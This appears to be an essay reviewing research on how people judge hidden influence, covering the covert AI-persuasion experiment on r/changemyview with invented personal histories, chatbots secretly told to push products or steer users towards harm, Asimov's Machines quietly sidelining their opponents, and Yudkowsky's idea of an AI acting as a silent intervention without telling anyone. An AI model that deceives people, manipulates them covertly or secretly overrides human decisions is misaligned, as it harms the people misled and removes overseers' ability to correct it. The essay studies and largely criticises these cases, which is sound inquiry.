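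The higher the percentage, the more readers lowered their ratings of the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability. Ratings of trustworthiness, caring and likability fell more for letters and other personal messages than for factual texts, while ratings of competence fell less. Asking the same questions before and after an announcement encourages people to change their answers, so the size of the drop may be exaggerated, and the differences between kinds of text are more informative.

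Readers' explanations also differed between factual and personal texts. Readers doubted the author's credibility or expertise in 39 comments on factual texts but only 7 on personal ones. They complained that the author was insincere, or that AI should not have been used there, in 51 comments on personal texts and 11 on factual ones. A reader of the hospital letter "just wanted some words of encouragement in their own voice". The most common kind of comment, however, was that the AI had helped in an acceptable way or made no difference.

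These readers were judging a person who had used AI, which isn't quite the same as judging an AI. Schilke and Reimann studied this kind of disclosure in 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people. According to Dibia's summary in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), disclosing AI use lowered trust because it made the work seem less legitimate, even among people who already suspected AI had been used. Nakano and colleagues report that trust fell less among those with a favourable view of AI. If legitimacy is the explanation, the loss may shrink as the practice becomes normal, just as few people now take offence at a typed letter.

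### Loving a picture and believing that a person made it

Labels also affect how people judge paintings and music. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews studies in which people found the same painting less beautiful, less profound and less valuable if they thought it was AI-made, even when they said they couldn't tell AI-made works from human ones. Outside the laboratory, though, pictures rarely come with a reliable label, so people have to guess who or what made them.

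In late 2024 the blog *Astral Codex Ten* posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked readers which ones a human had made. More than 11,000 people took part, and the typical score was 60%. Chen and colleagues analysed the answers of the 9,152 participants who named a favourite picture and judged whether a human had made it. These participants thought a human had made their favourite 77% of the time, while other people thought this about the same pictures 55% of the time. Chen and colleagues adjusted for how human each picture looked to everyone and how readily each person answered "human", and found that people were 22 percentage points more likely to give that answer for their favourite. The difference was almost the same for AI-made and human-made favourites.

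Even among the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% had an AI-made favourite. Of those who did, 80% thought a person had made it.

There are at least two ways to explain this. People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign that a person did. In the picture test they named their favourite after making all their guesses, which fits the first explanation. But Chen and colleagues also reanalysed a poetry experiment in which 230 people rated each poem *before* guessing who wrote it. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say "human", even though on average they preferred the AI's poems, so their enjoyment was a poor guide to who had written them. However, they may have begun to suspect an author before giving the rating, or wanted their two answers to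 agree.

In the same experiment, readers who were told that famous poets had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher than readers who thought an AI had. Some of that difference must be due to the poets' reputations, since the "human" label also included the poet's name.

To separate the two explanations, Chen and colleagues suggest drawing people's attention to another source of their pleasure. For example, an experimenter might play cheerful music and remark that it makes pictures look better. If people use their pleasure as evidence of a human maker, they should then rely on it less.

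People also sometimes call something AI-made just to say that it is bad. Dibia studied 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books and found that 4.4% clearly suggested AI authorship. Some reviewers had evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" to mean shallow or formulaic. So if people give low marks to work they suspect is AI-made, we can't infer that the suspicion lowered the marks. Experiments that assign the label at random avoid this problem.

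### Is it bias?

A label effect can have several explanations, and not all of them make it a mistake. It is a bias if the label changes a judgement it is irrelevant to. For example, a reader is biased if she finds a leaflet harder to understand because she thinks a machine wrote it, since the sentences are the same either way. But if she thinks the writer feels less sorry for her because it is a machine, she may be right.

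People may be inferring quality from the label. If they think AI systems often get things wrong, the label is evidence about the answers, just as the manufacturer's name was evidence about the tablets. This would explain why the label affected ratings of the medical answers' reliability, which most patients can't check, but not their clarity, which anyone can judge by reading. It explains less well why involving a doctor didn't help. A better test would be to have independent experts verify the answers, tell all participants the result, and see whether the label still matters.

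Another possibility is the effort heuristic, the habit of judging something's quality by how much work seems to have gone into it. In *Struggle Premium*, a survey of 70 people, mostly students, by Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2024), 73% said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but nobody had to pay anything. Wenger's studies provide better evidence, and it counts against this explanation because participants thought the AI's replies had taken more effort than the human ones. However, they may have answered as if a person had written the AI's replies. The AI and human replies also differed in wording, so an AI label could still make identical words seem to have taken less effort. An experimenter could test the role of effort by attributing the same message either to a person who spent an hour on it or to a person who wrote it quickly.

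Effort matters as more than a clue to quality. If Ana values the fact that her aunt gave up an hour of the evening for her, that hour still matters once Ana can see that the message is good, because she isn't using it just to judge the message's quality.

Some people may be prejudiced against AI. That should lower their ratings of everything, including clarity, but this didn't happen with the medical answers. Some of Nakano's readers do look biased. After the disclosure, 132 comments complained of a mechanical or unnatural style, but an AI had written all of each text and the researchers had chosen the highlighted sentences at random, so those sentences were no more mechanical than the rest. Suggestion could also explain these complaints, but they are mistaken either way. The lower beauty ratings for paintings are harder to classify. They are a mistake if people were rating only how the picture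 looked, but may not be if people were also rating what somebody had achieved in painting it.

Finally, people may be correctly judging that nobody cared. If so, the label should matter most when the message is personal and the question is about the writer's feelings. The studies broadly found this. Rubin's effect came mainly from replies about shared feeling and care. In Zhao's replication, the label clearly affected how far people thought the writer shared their feelings and wanted to help, but had a smaller, uncertain effect on whether they felt understood. Festor's question about emotional empathy was whether the author "seems to experience similar emotions or situations as the advisee". "No" is the correct answer if the author is a chatbot that feels nothing and has never been through a break-up.

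The people in Rubin's studies who believed the AI label were correct. The other group credited concern to a human who had never read their story. If either group made an error about care, it was the second, and "bias against AI" is a misleading name for the gap between them.

| Explanation | Comparison that would test it | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Inference about quality | The same advice under both labels, after experts have verified it | Reis: reliability fell but clarity didn't, and adding a doctor made no difference |
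| Effort heuristic | One message, which a person supposedly wrote quickly or slowly | Wenger: people thought the AI's replies took more effort, but the words differed too |
| Prejudice | An AI and an indifferent human as the supposed writers | Nakano: readers complained about the style of sentences chosen at random |
| Correct judgement that care was absent | Questions about the writer's feelings and about the text, asked separately | Rubin, Zhao and Festor: the label mattered to judgements of shared feeling |

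None of these experiments includes an indifferent human, which would be the most informative comparison. Researchers could show people the same comforting message and tell them it came from a friend, an AI, or a stranger who is paid per message and copies each one from a template. If people rate the stranger's message as low as the AI's, they are responding to the lack of care. If they rate the AI's lower still, they have something else against the AI. Greeting cards are another good comparison. Most people don't mind if a friend picks a printed verse that somebody else wrote, so if they object when the same friend has an AI draft four lines, they need a reason that doesn't apply to the card.

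The aunt who steered the shop raises the same issue. If Ana found out about her, she might be furious about the secrecy, but she would also learn that someone had worried about her for three years. Finding out about the AI system gives her no such consolation, unless the system cared about her. The shop and its takings would be the same either way, so Ana can reasonably wish it had been her aunt without thinking that the AI's part makes the shop's success worth less.

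## How do people react when hidden influence comes to light?

In April 2025, users of the Reddit forum r/changemyview made a discovery rather like the fictional Ana's, when the moderators announced that some of the most successful arguers of the previous few months had been AI accounts. The forum has about 3.8 million members. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view.

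### The experiment on r/changemyview

A team at the University of Zurich had run the accounts from November 2024 to March 2025 without telling the users, the moderators or Reddit. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's draft, describes the method. Software picked out new posts and assigned each at random to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, a language model received only the post. In the personalized one, a second model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the team used a model it had trained on comments that had earned deltas. The models generated sixteen candidate replies to each post, another model selected one through a knockout tournament, and an account posted it, usually about 15 minutes after the original post went up.

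Many of the replies included invented personal histories. One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. A third argued against a ban on paid surrogacy by claiming to have been a surrogate mother, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% claimed an identity in the first person and 64.7% appealed to personal experience.

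The draft reports that personalized replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with 3% for ordinary users' comments. Profiling people therefore seems to have added almost nothing. These figures should be treated with some caution, partly because the team never published them in a journal. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the analysis covers only 478 because the researchers dropped posts that were later deleted. If people who had changed their minds were less likely to delete their posts, the rates are too high. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, which is under 8%, but that counts every comment and so isn't directly comparable with the draft's rates. A delta is also easy to give, and it doesn't show whether the person's change of mind lasted.

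The moderators were furious. In their announcement, *META* (2025), the CMV Mod Team called the forum "a decidedly human space" and said they would have refused permission if anyone had asked. They filed a complaint and asked the university to advise against publication. One of them, Logan MacGregor, told the Washington Post that he felt violated, although he thought the researchers meant well. The researchers replied that people who know someone is trying to persuade them don't behave as they would with a real bad actor (Ho, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*).

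The university's ethics committee had told the researchers beforehand to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, a spokesperson explained in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. In one prompt, the researchers falsely told the AI that the users had given informed consent. The university gave the project's leader a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. The researchers eventually decided not to publish.

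Almost all of this is blame for the researchers, and we can't tell from it whether the people who awarded the deltas came away with worse opinions.

### Should they have changed their minds back?

Two anonymous readers disagreed in the comments on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). One asked why it mattered that an AI had written the Reddit comments, since the words, not their source, had the effect. The other wrote that he would change his mind about something he read online only if he felt he was talking to an actual person, and that he would become impossible to persuade if AI comments were everywhere.

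Each of them is right about a different kind of comment. Suppose a woman who wants to ban paid surrogacy reads that a ban would only send couples abroad, to countries with fewer safeguards. She can check that claim, and if it is true, it counts against the ban no matter who wrote it. But if she reads "I was a surrogate, and they treated me well," she has only the writer's word for it. If she then learns that the writer was never a surrogate, she has lost a piece of evidence, and she should trust her new opinion less, in proportion to how much it relied on that comment.

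A human who invented the same story would give her the same reason to discount it. But a language model's claim to have been a surrogate must be false, while a stranger's might be true.

The tournament is another reason for caution, because a model chose the posted reply as the most persuasive of sixteen, which would make the case seem stronger to a reader than it is. But this is a smaller worry than the invented life stories, because the forum requires every direct reply to challenge the post, so users knew they were reading one side.

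This doesn't mean she should go back to wanting the ban. Her old opinion may have rested on something she half remembered from a television programme, and holding it first doesn't make it more likely to be right. She should go through the arguments again without the testimony. If she still finds them good, her opinion is as well supported as if a person had written them, because here the origin mattered only as evidence. She may still have lost something if she went to the forum wanting another person to take the trouble to persuade her.

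Nobody seems to have asked the people who gave the 137 deltas whether they kept their new opinions, so we don't know how many reacted in any of these ways.

### A book or a dollar

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) offered people money in place of a book they had chosen, both before and after revealing attempts to influence that choice. They asked 2,012 American readers of e-books to choose one book from a large catalogue to receive after the study. Software had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top. Others talked to a chatbot, which in some groups had instructions to push those books. Afterwards, everyone could keep their book or take one dollar instead. The researchers then explained what they had been doing, identified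 the sponsored books, and offered the same choice again.

| How the participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Change in the share keeping their book after the reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | −1.2 points (could be chance) |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot that pushed sponsored books | 61.2% | About −5 points |
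| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | −5.0 points |
| The same, with instructions to hide the pushing | 40.7% | About −5 points |

Before the reveal, between 30% and 39% of each group kept their book, and the differences between groups were no larger than chance could explain. So while the steering stayed secret, people whom a chatbot had persuaded to choose a book valued it about as much as people who had found theirs on a search page.

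Finding out about the hidden influence lowered the share of people who kept their book by five points. Salvi and colleagues describe the fall as modest, and most people who had kept their book still kept it. But only about 35% had kept it in the first place, so on balance roughly one in seven of them switched to the dollar.

This result comes closer than any other here to measuring the value of an outcome rather than anger at whoever influenced it. But the value people placed on the book fell as much in the group that had the warning and saw the labels throughout as in the groups that didn't. If concealment had spoiled the book, people who had been told should have minded less. The researchers suggest that people learned more from the explanation afterwards, which presented the study as one about manipulation by AI, than from the labels.

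The participants also hadn't read their books. They knew little about them beyond a short description and what the chatbot had said, so learning that it had been trying to sell them something gave them reason to expect a worse read. The sponsored books were in fact no worse on average, because software had picked them at random, but that is easy to overlook. Ana, by contrast, had already had her three profitable years when she found out. A comparable reader would have finished the book and loved it before learning about the sales effort, and nobody offered such a reader a dollar for the book.

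The experiment also had no human bookseller. No study from 2025 or 2026 that reveals an AI's hidden role appears to vary both whether the influence was secret and whether it came from a person or an AI. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) had participants chat with an AI and with a member of the research team, and told them afterwards which was which. But its follow-up questions were about the AI partner, and participants had nothing to keep or give up. The participants in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) knew from the start that they were talking to an AI. They learned its hidden aim at the end and rated whether that aim was morally wrong, which is a question about blame.

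When people react badly to learning that an AI secretly influenced them, we can't yet tell how much they are reacting to the secrecy and how much to the AI. Salvi's method could separate the two by using four groups of readers. A chatbot would advise two groups and a human bookseller the other two. Within each pair, one adviser would admit to being on commission and the other would hide it. Secrecy would be the cause if people gave up their books mainly when the adviser hid the commission, and the kind of agent would be the cause if they did so mainly when the adviser was a chatbot.

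### Does knowing change what people do?

Well before chatbots, economists and psychologists had studied a milder kind of hidden influence called a nudge. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves all the options open, as a pre-ticked box does. Critics complained that nudges work only because people don't notice them, which researchers can test by pointing them out.

*Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (Loewenstein, Bryce, Hagmann and Rajpal, 2015) reports an experiment in which roughly 750 people filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that tells doctors which treatments you would want if you became too ill to say. The form had a default answer already selected. Some people were told about the default before they chose, and others only afterwards, when they could revise their answers. The default still influenced both groups.

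The people who learned about the nudge afterwards are in the situation most like Ana's, and they mostly kept the choice it had led them to. They may have agreed with that choice on reflection, but status quo bias could equally explain why they kept it.

Bruns and colleagues found much the same with real money in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018). In a laboratory experiment with around 350 participants, a default amount raised contributions to climate protection. Telling participants that the default might influence them, or what it was for, or both, made no significant difference. The researchers also measured reactance, the irritation people feel when they think someone is restricting their freedom, and found no evidence that it altered the effect of being told.

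How free people feel is separate from what they do, and they are bad at predicting it. In experiments by Jonas Wachner, Marieke Adriaanse and Denise de Ridder, people who imagined a default expected it to make them feel less autonomous, but people who faced one didn't report feeling that way. Surveys that describe a nudge and ask whether people would mind it may therefore exaggerate how much they mind at the time. But feeling free doesn't show that the nudge left their autonomy intact, since a skilled manipulator would also leave people feeling free.

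In a small experiment with an AI, how persuasive people found a chatbot didn't match how much it changed their opinions, even within the same conversation. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people put on virtual-reality headsets and argue with the chatbot about opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received readings of their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to adapt its tone. At first, people didn't know this, and they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the readings and 2.33 when it didn't. After the researchers told them about the sensing halfway through, the ratings dropped and the gap shrank to 0.33. But people's opinions moved towards the chatbot's about as much after the announcement as before it.

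Wei and colleagues point out that the announcement always came at the midpoint, so people may have rated the later conversations lower because they were tired of arguing in a headset. With 24 participants, the study could also have missed a real change in how far opinions moved. Still, people who say they didn't find a chatbot convincing may be judging the chatbot rather than reporting how it affected them.

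Other experiments have found that disclosure does protect people. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) assigned 1,500 people to see a label saying they would talk to an AI, a notice that the chatbot intended to persuade them, or neither, before a conversation about policy. Disclosing the intent reduced persuasion. The AI label added little, since 98% of the people who saw neither message realized they were talking to a chatbot.

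Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) found the largest effect, in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice, unaware that it had been told to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky investments. For about half of them, a notice appeared after the third reply saying that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the screen tagged manipulative replies, and anyone who clicked on one could see the tactic, how it might be working on them and what it was meant to achieve. The warned group's beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of people who saw no warnings. The warned group also rated the chatbot as less ethical and its advice as more biased.

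The warnings were unusually accurate because the software took them from the chatbot's own record of which tactic it planned to use. When Smith and colleagues had another model identify the tactics from the conversation alone, its answers barely matched those of human judges. A real user would get much less accurate warnings.

Telling people may have made so much difference here, and so little with the advance directives, because the warnings explained much more and came while people could still argue back. The aims were different too. Many people would be content to have contributed to climate protection, so learning that a default encouraged the contribution gives them no reason to take it back, but few people want a chatbot to talk them into a bad investment. Perhaps people resist an influence they discover mainly when they dislike what it was leading them to do. None of these experiments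 tested that directly, but if it is right, most people in Ana's place would keep the shop open.

### Who gets the blame?

Learning that someone was manipulated also changes how responsible we think they are. Philosophers debate this using thought experiments in which a neuroscientist manipulates someone by pressing a button, and psychologists have asked ordinary people about simpler stories.

*Manipulating Morality* (2015), by Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw, reports five studies of how people judge someone who does wrong under pressure from a situation that somebody else created. Suppose a landlord cuts off a tenant's heating in January and the tenant steals firewood from a neighbour. In one version the landlord only wanted to save money, and in the other he wanted the tenant to steal. The tenant is just as cold and takes just as much wood in both. In stories of this kind, people blamed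 the wrongdoer less if whoever created the situation had intended the wrong act.

Blame was reduced only if the person did exactly what the third party intended. If the landlord hoped the tenant would steal firewood but the tenant broke into a car, the landlord's plan would not reduce the tenant's blame. Phillips and Shaw traced the effect to how people saw causation. When the act matched the plan, people saw the third party as controlling the person who acted.

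Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo studied manipulation in seven experiments, published in 2017 as *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*. The first confirmed that people hold a manipulated person less responsible. The others tested which features of the manipulation mattered. Responsibility fell most when the manipulator bypassed the person's mental states, so that what she thought or wanted made no difference to what happened. Ordinary people therefore seem to share philosophers' suspicion of this kind of manipulation. They would presumably hold Ana more responsible for opening on Sundays if the system had filled the street with customers and left her to notice them than if it had made her open regardless of what she thought.

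Both sets of experiments measure responsibility, mostly for bad acts, and people may assign credit for good acts differently. Neither set measures whether the result itself was better or worse, and the neighbour loses the same firewood whatever the landlord intended.

### Help that works because nobody notices it

So far, revealing hidden influence has either had no effect or made things look worse. Research on couples suggests that some kinds of help are better when they stay hidden.

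Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler studied 68 couples for *Invisible Support and Adjustment to Stress* (2000). One partner in each couple was a law graduate about to take the New York bar examination. Both partners kept daily diaries for about a month. The examinee recorded whether the other had given them any emotional support, and the other recorded whether they had given any. The two diaries often disagreed. Examinees tended to feel more depressed after support they had noticed, and they did best when their partner reported giving support but they reported receiving none.

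A diary study can't show whether the support or the distress came first. Partners presumably offer more obvious comfort to someone who is visibly distressed, which would make noticed support look harmful. Bolger and David Amarel therefore ran three experiments, published in 2007, with women who were expecting to give a speech. Another student, secretly working for the researchers, helped some of them openly and others indirectly, for example by asking the experimenter a question that drew out useful advice. Women who got indirect help were calmer than those who got none, while open help had no effect or made them more anxious. This seems to be because people who are helped openly can tell that somebody thinks they aren't coping.

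Later work suggests that the advantage of hidden support is less general. Maisel and Gable (2009) found that it depended on how well the support showed understanding and care for the person's needs. Responsive support of this kind was associated with better moods even when the recipient noticed it, while hidden support that wasn't responsive had no benefit. Girme, Overall and Simpson (2013) filmed 61 couples discussing a personal goal. Visible comfort helped distressed people during the discussion. Invisible emotional support had no noticeable effect then, but it predicted more progress towards the goal over the following year.

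These studies measure mood and progress, which are at least part of how well a person's life is going. They are good evidence against the idea that hidden help must be bad for the person who gets it. If Ana had seen a notice about the system every morning, it might well have made her more anxious.

But invisible support is rather different from hidden direction. A husband who quietly does the washing-up before his wife's examination isn't directing anything, he loves her, and she could see the clean plates if she looked. More importantly, the researchers didn't reveal the help as part of the experiment. If hidden help works because it lets people go on believing that they are coping alone, it protects the belief that Ana lost. The bar candidates probably wouldn't have minded learning about the washing-up, because they still had to sit the examination themselves, but someone would mind learning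 that her husband had also secretly tried to influence the examiners.

### What people pay to stay in charge

Ana might object to the system simply because it made decisions that were hers to make. Many people say they care about making their own decisions, but doing so usually also has practical advantages, so it is hard to tell whether they value it for its own sake.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Bartling, Fehr and Herz separated the two with a laboratory experiment. Participants could make a decision about a risky project themselves or hand it over to another participant.

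1. Each participant stated how much effort the other person would have to put in before they would hand the decision over. At exactly that level of effort, keeping control and giving it up should have been equally attractive.
2. Each of the two options led to certain sums of money with certain probabilities. The researchers later offered those sums and probabilities to the same participants as plain lotteries, with nothing to decide, and asked how much each lottery was worth to them.
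3. If people cared only about the money, the two lotteries should have been worth the same. In fact, the lottery that came from handing over the decision was worth about 17% more on average.

If keeping control led to a lottery that a participant valued at 100 francs, she would, on average, let someone else decide only if that led to a lottery worth about 117. She gave up about 17 francs to stay in charge, and a large majority of participants gave up something.

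In *The Control Premium* (2014), Owens, Grossman and Fackler found a similar preference with a simpler choice. People could bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and they gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to bet on themselves.

This measures how much people want control, not the value of the result, since a franc earned by delegating buys as much as any other. But it does show that "you got the money" is a poor reply to someone whose decision was taken away, because many people will pay to prevent that when they can. People did hand over the decision once the gain was large enough, which suggests a limit. Ana's alternative was a closed shop, so she might well have accepted the system's help on those terms.

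The participants could decide how much control was worth to them only because they knew when they were giving it up. Ana thought she was in charge for all three years, so she never had reason to make that decision.

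## Would a good future secretly run by an AI be worth less?

In Isaac Asimov's 1950 short story *The Evitable Conflict*, nearly everyone on Earth has lost their say over the future without knowing it, just as Ana did with one shop.

### The Machines

The story is set in 2052. Four computers called the Machines manage the world economy by working out what people should produce, where, and how much. Famine and unemployment have disappeared. Everybody knows about the Machines but thinks of them as calculators whose advice an executive is free to ignore.

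Then a few small things go wrong. World Steel produces too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind, and output drops at the Almaden mercury mines. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, finds that several of the people involved belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He concludes that they are ignoring instructions in order to discredit the Machines, and plans to outlaw the society.

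Susan Calvin, a psychologist of robots, tells him he has it backwards. When an executive disobeys a Machine, the Machine learns that he tends to disobey and adjusts its next instructions so that his disobedience produces the result it wanted. The mistakes are therefore deliberate. The Machines have decided that humanity would suffer without them, so they are removing their opponents from positions of influence as gently as they can. One man, for example, loses his factory but gets another job. The Machines don't explain any of this, because knowing it would make people unhappy.

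Most people in the story have lost nothing they would notice. They eat well and go to work, and nothing suggests that the Machines choose their spouses. But their disobedience no longer has any effect, since the Machines have already allowed for it, much as Yudkowsky's top-up AI allows for whatever you earn. They can't switch the Machines off either, because anyone who might try loses the power to do so. And they no longer decide what the economy is for. Calvin suggests that people might be happier as farmers, or in one enormous city, or in a society of castes. The Machines will lead them to whatever way of life would make them happiest, preferably without telling them.

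When Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future, Calvin replies that it never had any, because people were always at the mercy of the weather, the fortunes of war and economic forces they didn't understand.

She is right that nobody was in control before, but people may still have lost something. A drought doesn't respond to what a farmer does. If he digs a channel from the river, he gets a better harvest, and the drought doesn't then dry up the river to cancel the gain. The Machines do respond in that way. People could improve their lives by learning how the weather worked, but if they learned how the Machines worked, the Machines would just take that into account.

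### A God who keeps his distance

Theologians have long asked why a perfectly good God would leave so much to people who manage it badly. In *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), the philosopher of religion John Hick answers that God wants people to become good through their own choices. According to Hick, honesty is more valuable in someone who has often wanted to lie and has learned not to than in someone God created honest. He traces the idea to Irenaeus, a second-century bishop who thought God made human beings unfinished.

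People can choose freely in this sense only if God isn't too obviously there. A boy who leaves the biscuits alone while his mother is watching hasn't shown much about his honesty. Hick therefore thinks God keeps an "epistemic distance". He means that the world looks as though there might be no God, so people can ignore God or come to believe in him without his presence overwhelming them.

Hick also thinks good character needs a world where things can go wrong. He imagines a paradise in which a murderer's knife turns to paper, stolen money reappears in the bank and a falling child floats to the ground. Nobody there could injure anyone, so nobody would have any use for courage or kindness. There would also be no reliable laws of nature to learn, because exceptions would keep occurring.

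J. L. Mackie asked in 1955 why God couldn't have created people who always freely chose to do right. Hick replies by comparing such people to a hypnotist's patient. If the hypnotist plants the suggestion that she should trust him, her trust will feel free to her, but it won't be worth much to him, since he knows he put it there. This explains well why God would want faith that he hadn't implanted. It is less convincing about kindness between people, because a neighbour who brings you soup when you are ill still helps you, even if someone else made her kind.

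The best-known objection to Hick is that developing character doesn't justify so much suffering. Many children die before they can develop any character at all, and a famine harms far more people than it improves. Hick admits that a great deal of suffering seems to do nobody any good, and he calls it a mystery. He also relies on a life after death in which everyone eventually completes the development that began on Earth, and he doesn't think the suffering would be justified without it.

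An AI couldn't promise anyone a life after death. If it could stop a famine but let it continue so that people could practise compassion, the children who starved would get nothing in return. Hick's argument therefore gives an AI much less reason to hold back than it gives God. That leaves the claim that a world whose inhabitants became good by their own choices is better than an equally happy one whose inhabitants were good from the start. You can accept that claim and still think it wrong to let a single child go hungry to bring about the better world.

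### A voice that nobody hears

In *The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI's biggest problem* (2025), the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel applies Hick's idea to AI. She starts with a story from the Talmud, the central text of Jewish law. Rabbi Eliezer, arguing with the other sages about a point of law, makes a stream run backwards to prove that God agrees with him. A voice from heaven confirms that he is right. Rabbi Yoshua answers that the law is not in heaven, and the majority overrules the voice. The prophet Elijah later reports that God smiled and said that his children had triumphed over him.

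Samuel put the story to two AI researchers who share the rabbis' names. Yoshua Bengio agreed with his namesake, telling her that human values come from emotion and compassion as well as reason, so they aren't an external truth that a superior intelligence could look up for us. If people could safely build a superintelligent AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky would like it to work out what everyone would want if they knew everything it knew, and then act on that. If it found that most people would want a certain laboratory in North Korea destroyed, the AI should perhaps destroy the laboratory without telling anyone. He suggested that the ethical course might be for it "to be the silent divine intervention", so that nobody has to decide whether to listen to a voice that knows better.

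Hick's God stays hidden so that people can make up their own minds, and then largely lets them do so. Yudkowsky's silent AI would also stay hidden, but it would decide for them. The sages in the Talmud could overrule the voice only because they heard it. If God had quietly changed the minds of three of them overnight, the vote would have gone his way without giving anyone a chance to refuse.

Some decisions also have no correct answer for an AI to find. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whom Samuel interviewed, works on hard choices, in which neither option is better and the two aren't equally good either. A woman who wants to be both a nun and a mother faces one. Chang would want an AI to recognize such a choice and hand it back to the people concerned. An AI that secretly made the choice for them couldn't be justified by knowing which option was better, because neither is.

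The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold worry that a morally superior AI might be so good at restricting us that "we don't notice the fences", and they ask whether we want to live in a "well-curated moral zoo". But they also point out that losing the freedom to behave badly is often progress, as it was when countries banned slavery and child labour. This is a fair reply to Hick's view that goodness needs the option of doing wrong, since few people would make child labour legal again so that factory owners could choose not to use it. Still, people campaigned for those bans, argued about them and passed them, whereas people living in the zoo would have had no part in deciding how they were restricted.

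### Better rules instead of better outcomes

An AI might be able to help people without leaving them so little to do. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky starts from the legal doctrine that courts should follow earlier decisions. He argues that one purpose of the doctrine is to make the law predictable, even though later judges ought to know more than earlier ones. If a judge ignored precedent and reached the ideal verdict in every case, people couldn't sign a contract with any confidence about what it meant.

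He thinks that a powerful AI could treat the world in a similar way, by giving it better rules and then leaving people to do what they can with them. The rules would have to be stable and simple enough to understand. He notes that nobody prays to gravity to spare an aeroplane, the way people pray to gods, because gravity makes no exceptions and engineers have learned to work with it. If an AI changed the world so that wounds never became infected, surgeons would still need skill, climbers would still break their legs, and anyone could plan around the new fact. This is very different from Hick's paradise, where a separate miracle saves each falling child.

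By this standard, existing legal systems do badly because no one can know all the laws. Yudkowsky half-seriously proposes a constitutional requirement that one person be able to read the entire law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night.

The obvious objection is that whoever chooses the rules is also steering. One reader of the essay said that the AI would still determine what everybody did unless it made the world so simple that people could outthink it. If it can foresee where every possible set of rules leads, it picks the future when it picks the rules. It is like Mele's goddess, who never interferes with Ernie because she arranged everything before he existed. Another reader doubted that the improved rules could be simple. Applying a rule such as "nobody suffers pointlessly" takes judgement, so people might still end up living under an alien mind.

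The first objection is right about the AI, but stable rules may still be better for people than constant intervention, because what happens to you still depends on what you do, as it did with the flat gift of $1,000,000. It also matters how much the AI was trying to control. A town council that builds a bridge knows that more people will cross the river, but it would be much stranger for the council to put the same bridge at a certain spot so that you in particular would meet your future wife on it.

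Stable rules are also compatible with secrecy in a way that constant intervention isn't, because people can work them out without being told, as they did with the laws of motion. If an AI had secretly ended infection, people could still learn everything they needed to plan their lives, and they would be wrong only about why infection had ended. But they couldn't repeal the rule, and they might want to if it concerned something more controversial.

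### Do good results justify rule?

Political philosophers disagree about whether anything is wrong with a ruler who rules well. Richard Arneson, in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), argues that we should judge a political system only by its results. A vote gives you power over other people as well as over yourself, and he thinks nobody is entitled to such power unless the system that grants it produces better results than the alternatives would. On this view, if the Machines govern better than any parliament, people have no right to get power back from them.

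Niko Kolodny argues in *Rule Over None* (2014) that being under someone else's rule can be objectionable in itself, because it can make you that person's inferior. He thinks an equal chance to influence decisions prevents this, so democracy matters even when a wise king would decide better. Pettit makes a similar complaint about the kind master.

Kolodny's view is harder to apply if the ruler is an AI. He is concerned with relations between people, and being subject to something impersonal, such as the climate, does not make anyone a social inferior. If the Machines are also impersonal, they leave all human beings equally powerless without putting anyone above anyone else. If a Machine counts as a person, everyone is beneath it. If a company or a government secretly controls the AI, the objection applies in full, because some people are then ruling the rest without their knowledge.

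Arneson's view also leaves room for results other than comfort and safety. Someone could agree that only results matter, but count how far people's lives are their own doing as an important result. She might then reject the Machines for producing the wrong results.

An experiment by Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman, *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), shows that the procedure can also change the results. Students played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both cheat. They then voted on whether to introduce a fine that would remove the advantage of cheating a cooperative partner. A computer randomly decided whether to count the votes. If it didn't, it randomly decided whether to introduce the fine. The students learned whether the fine applied and whether their vote or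 the computer had decided this.

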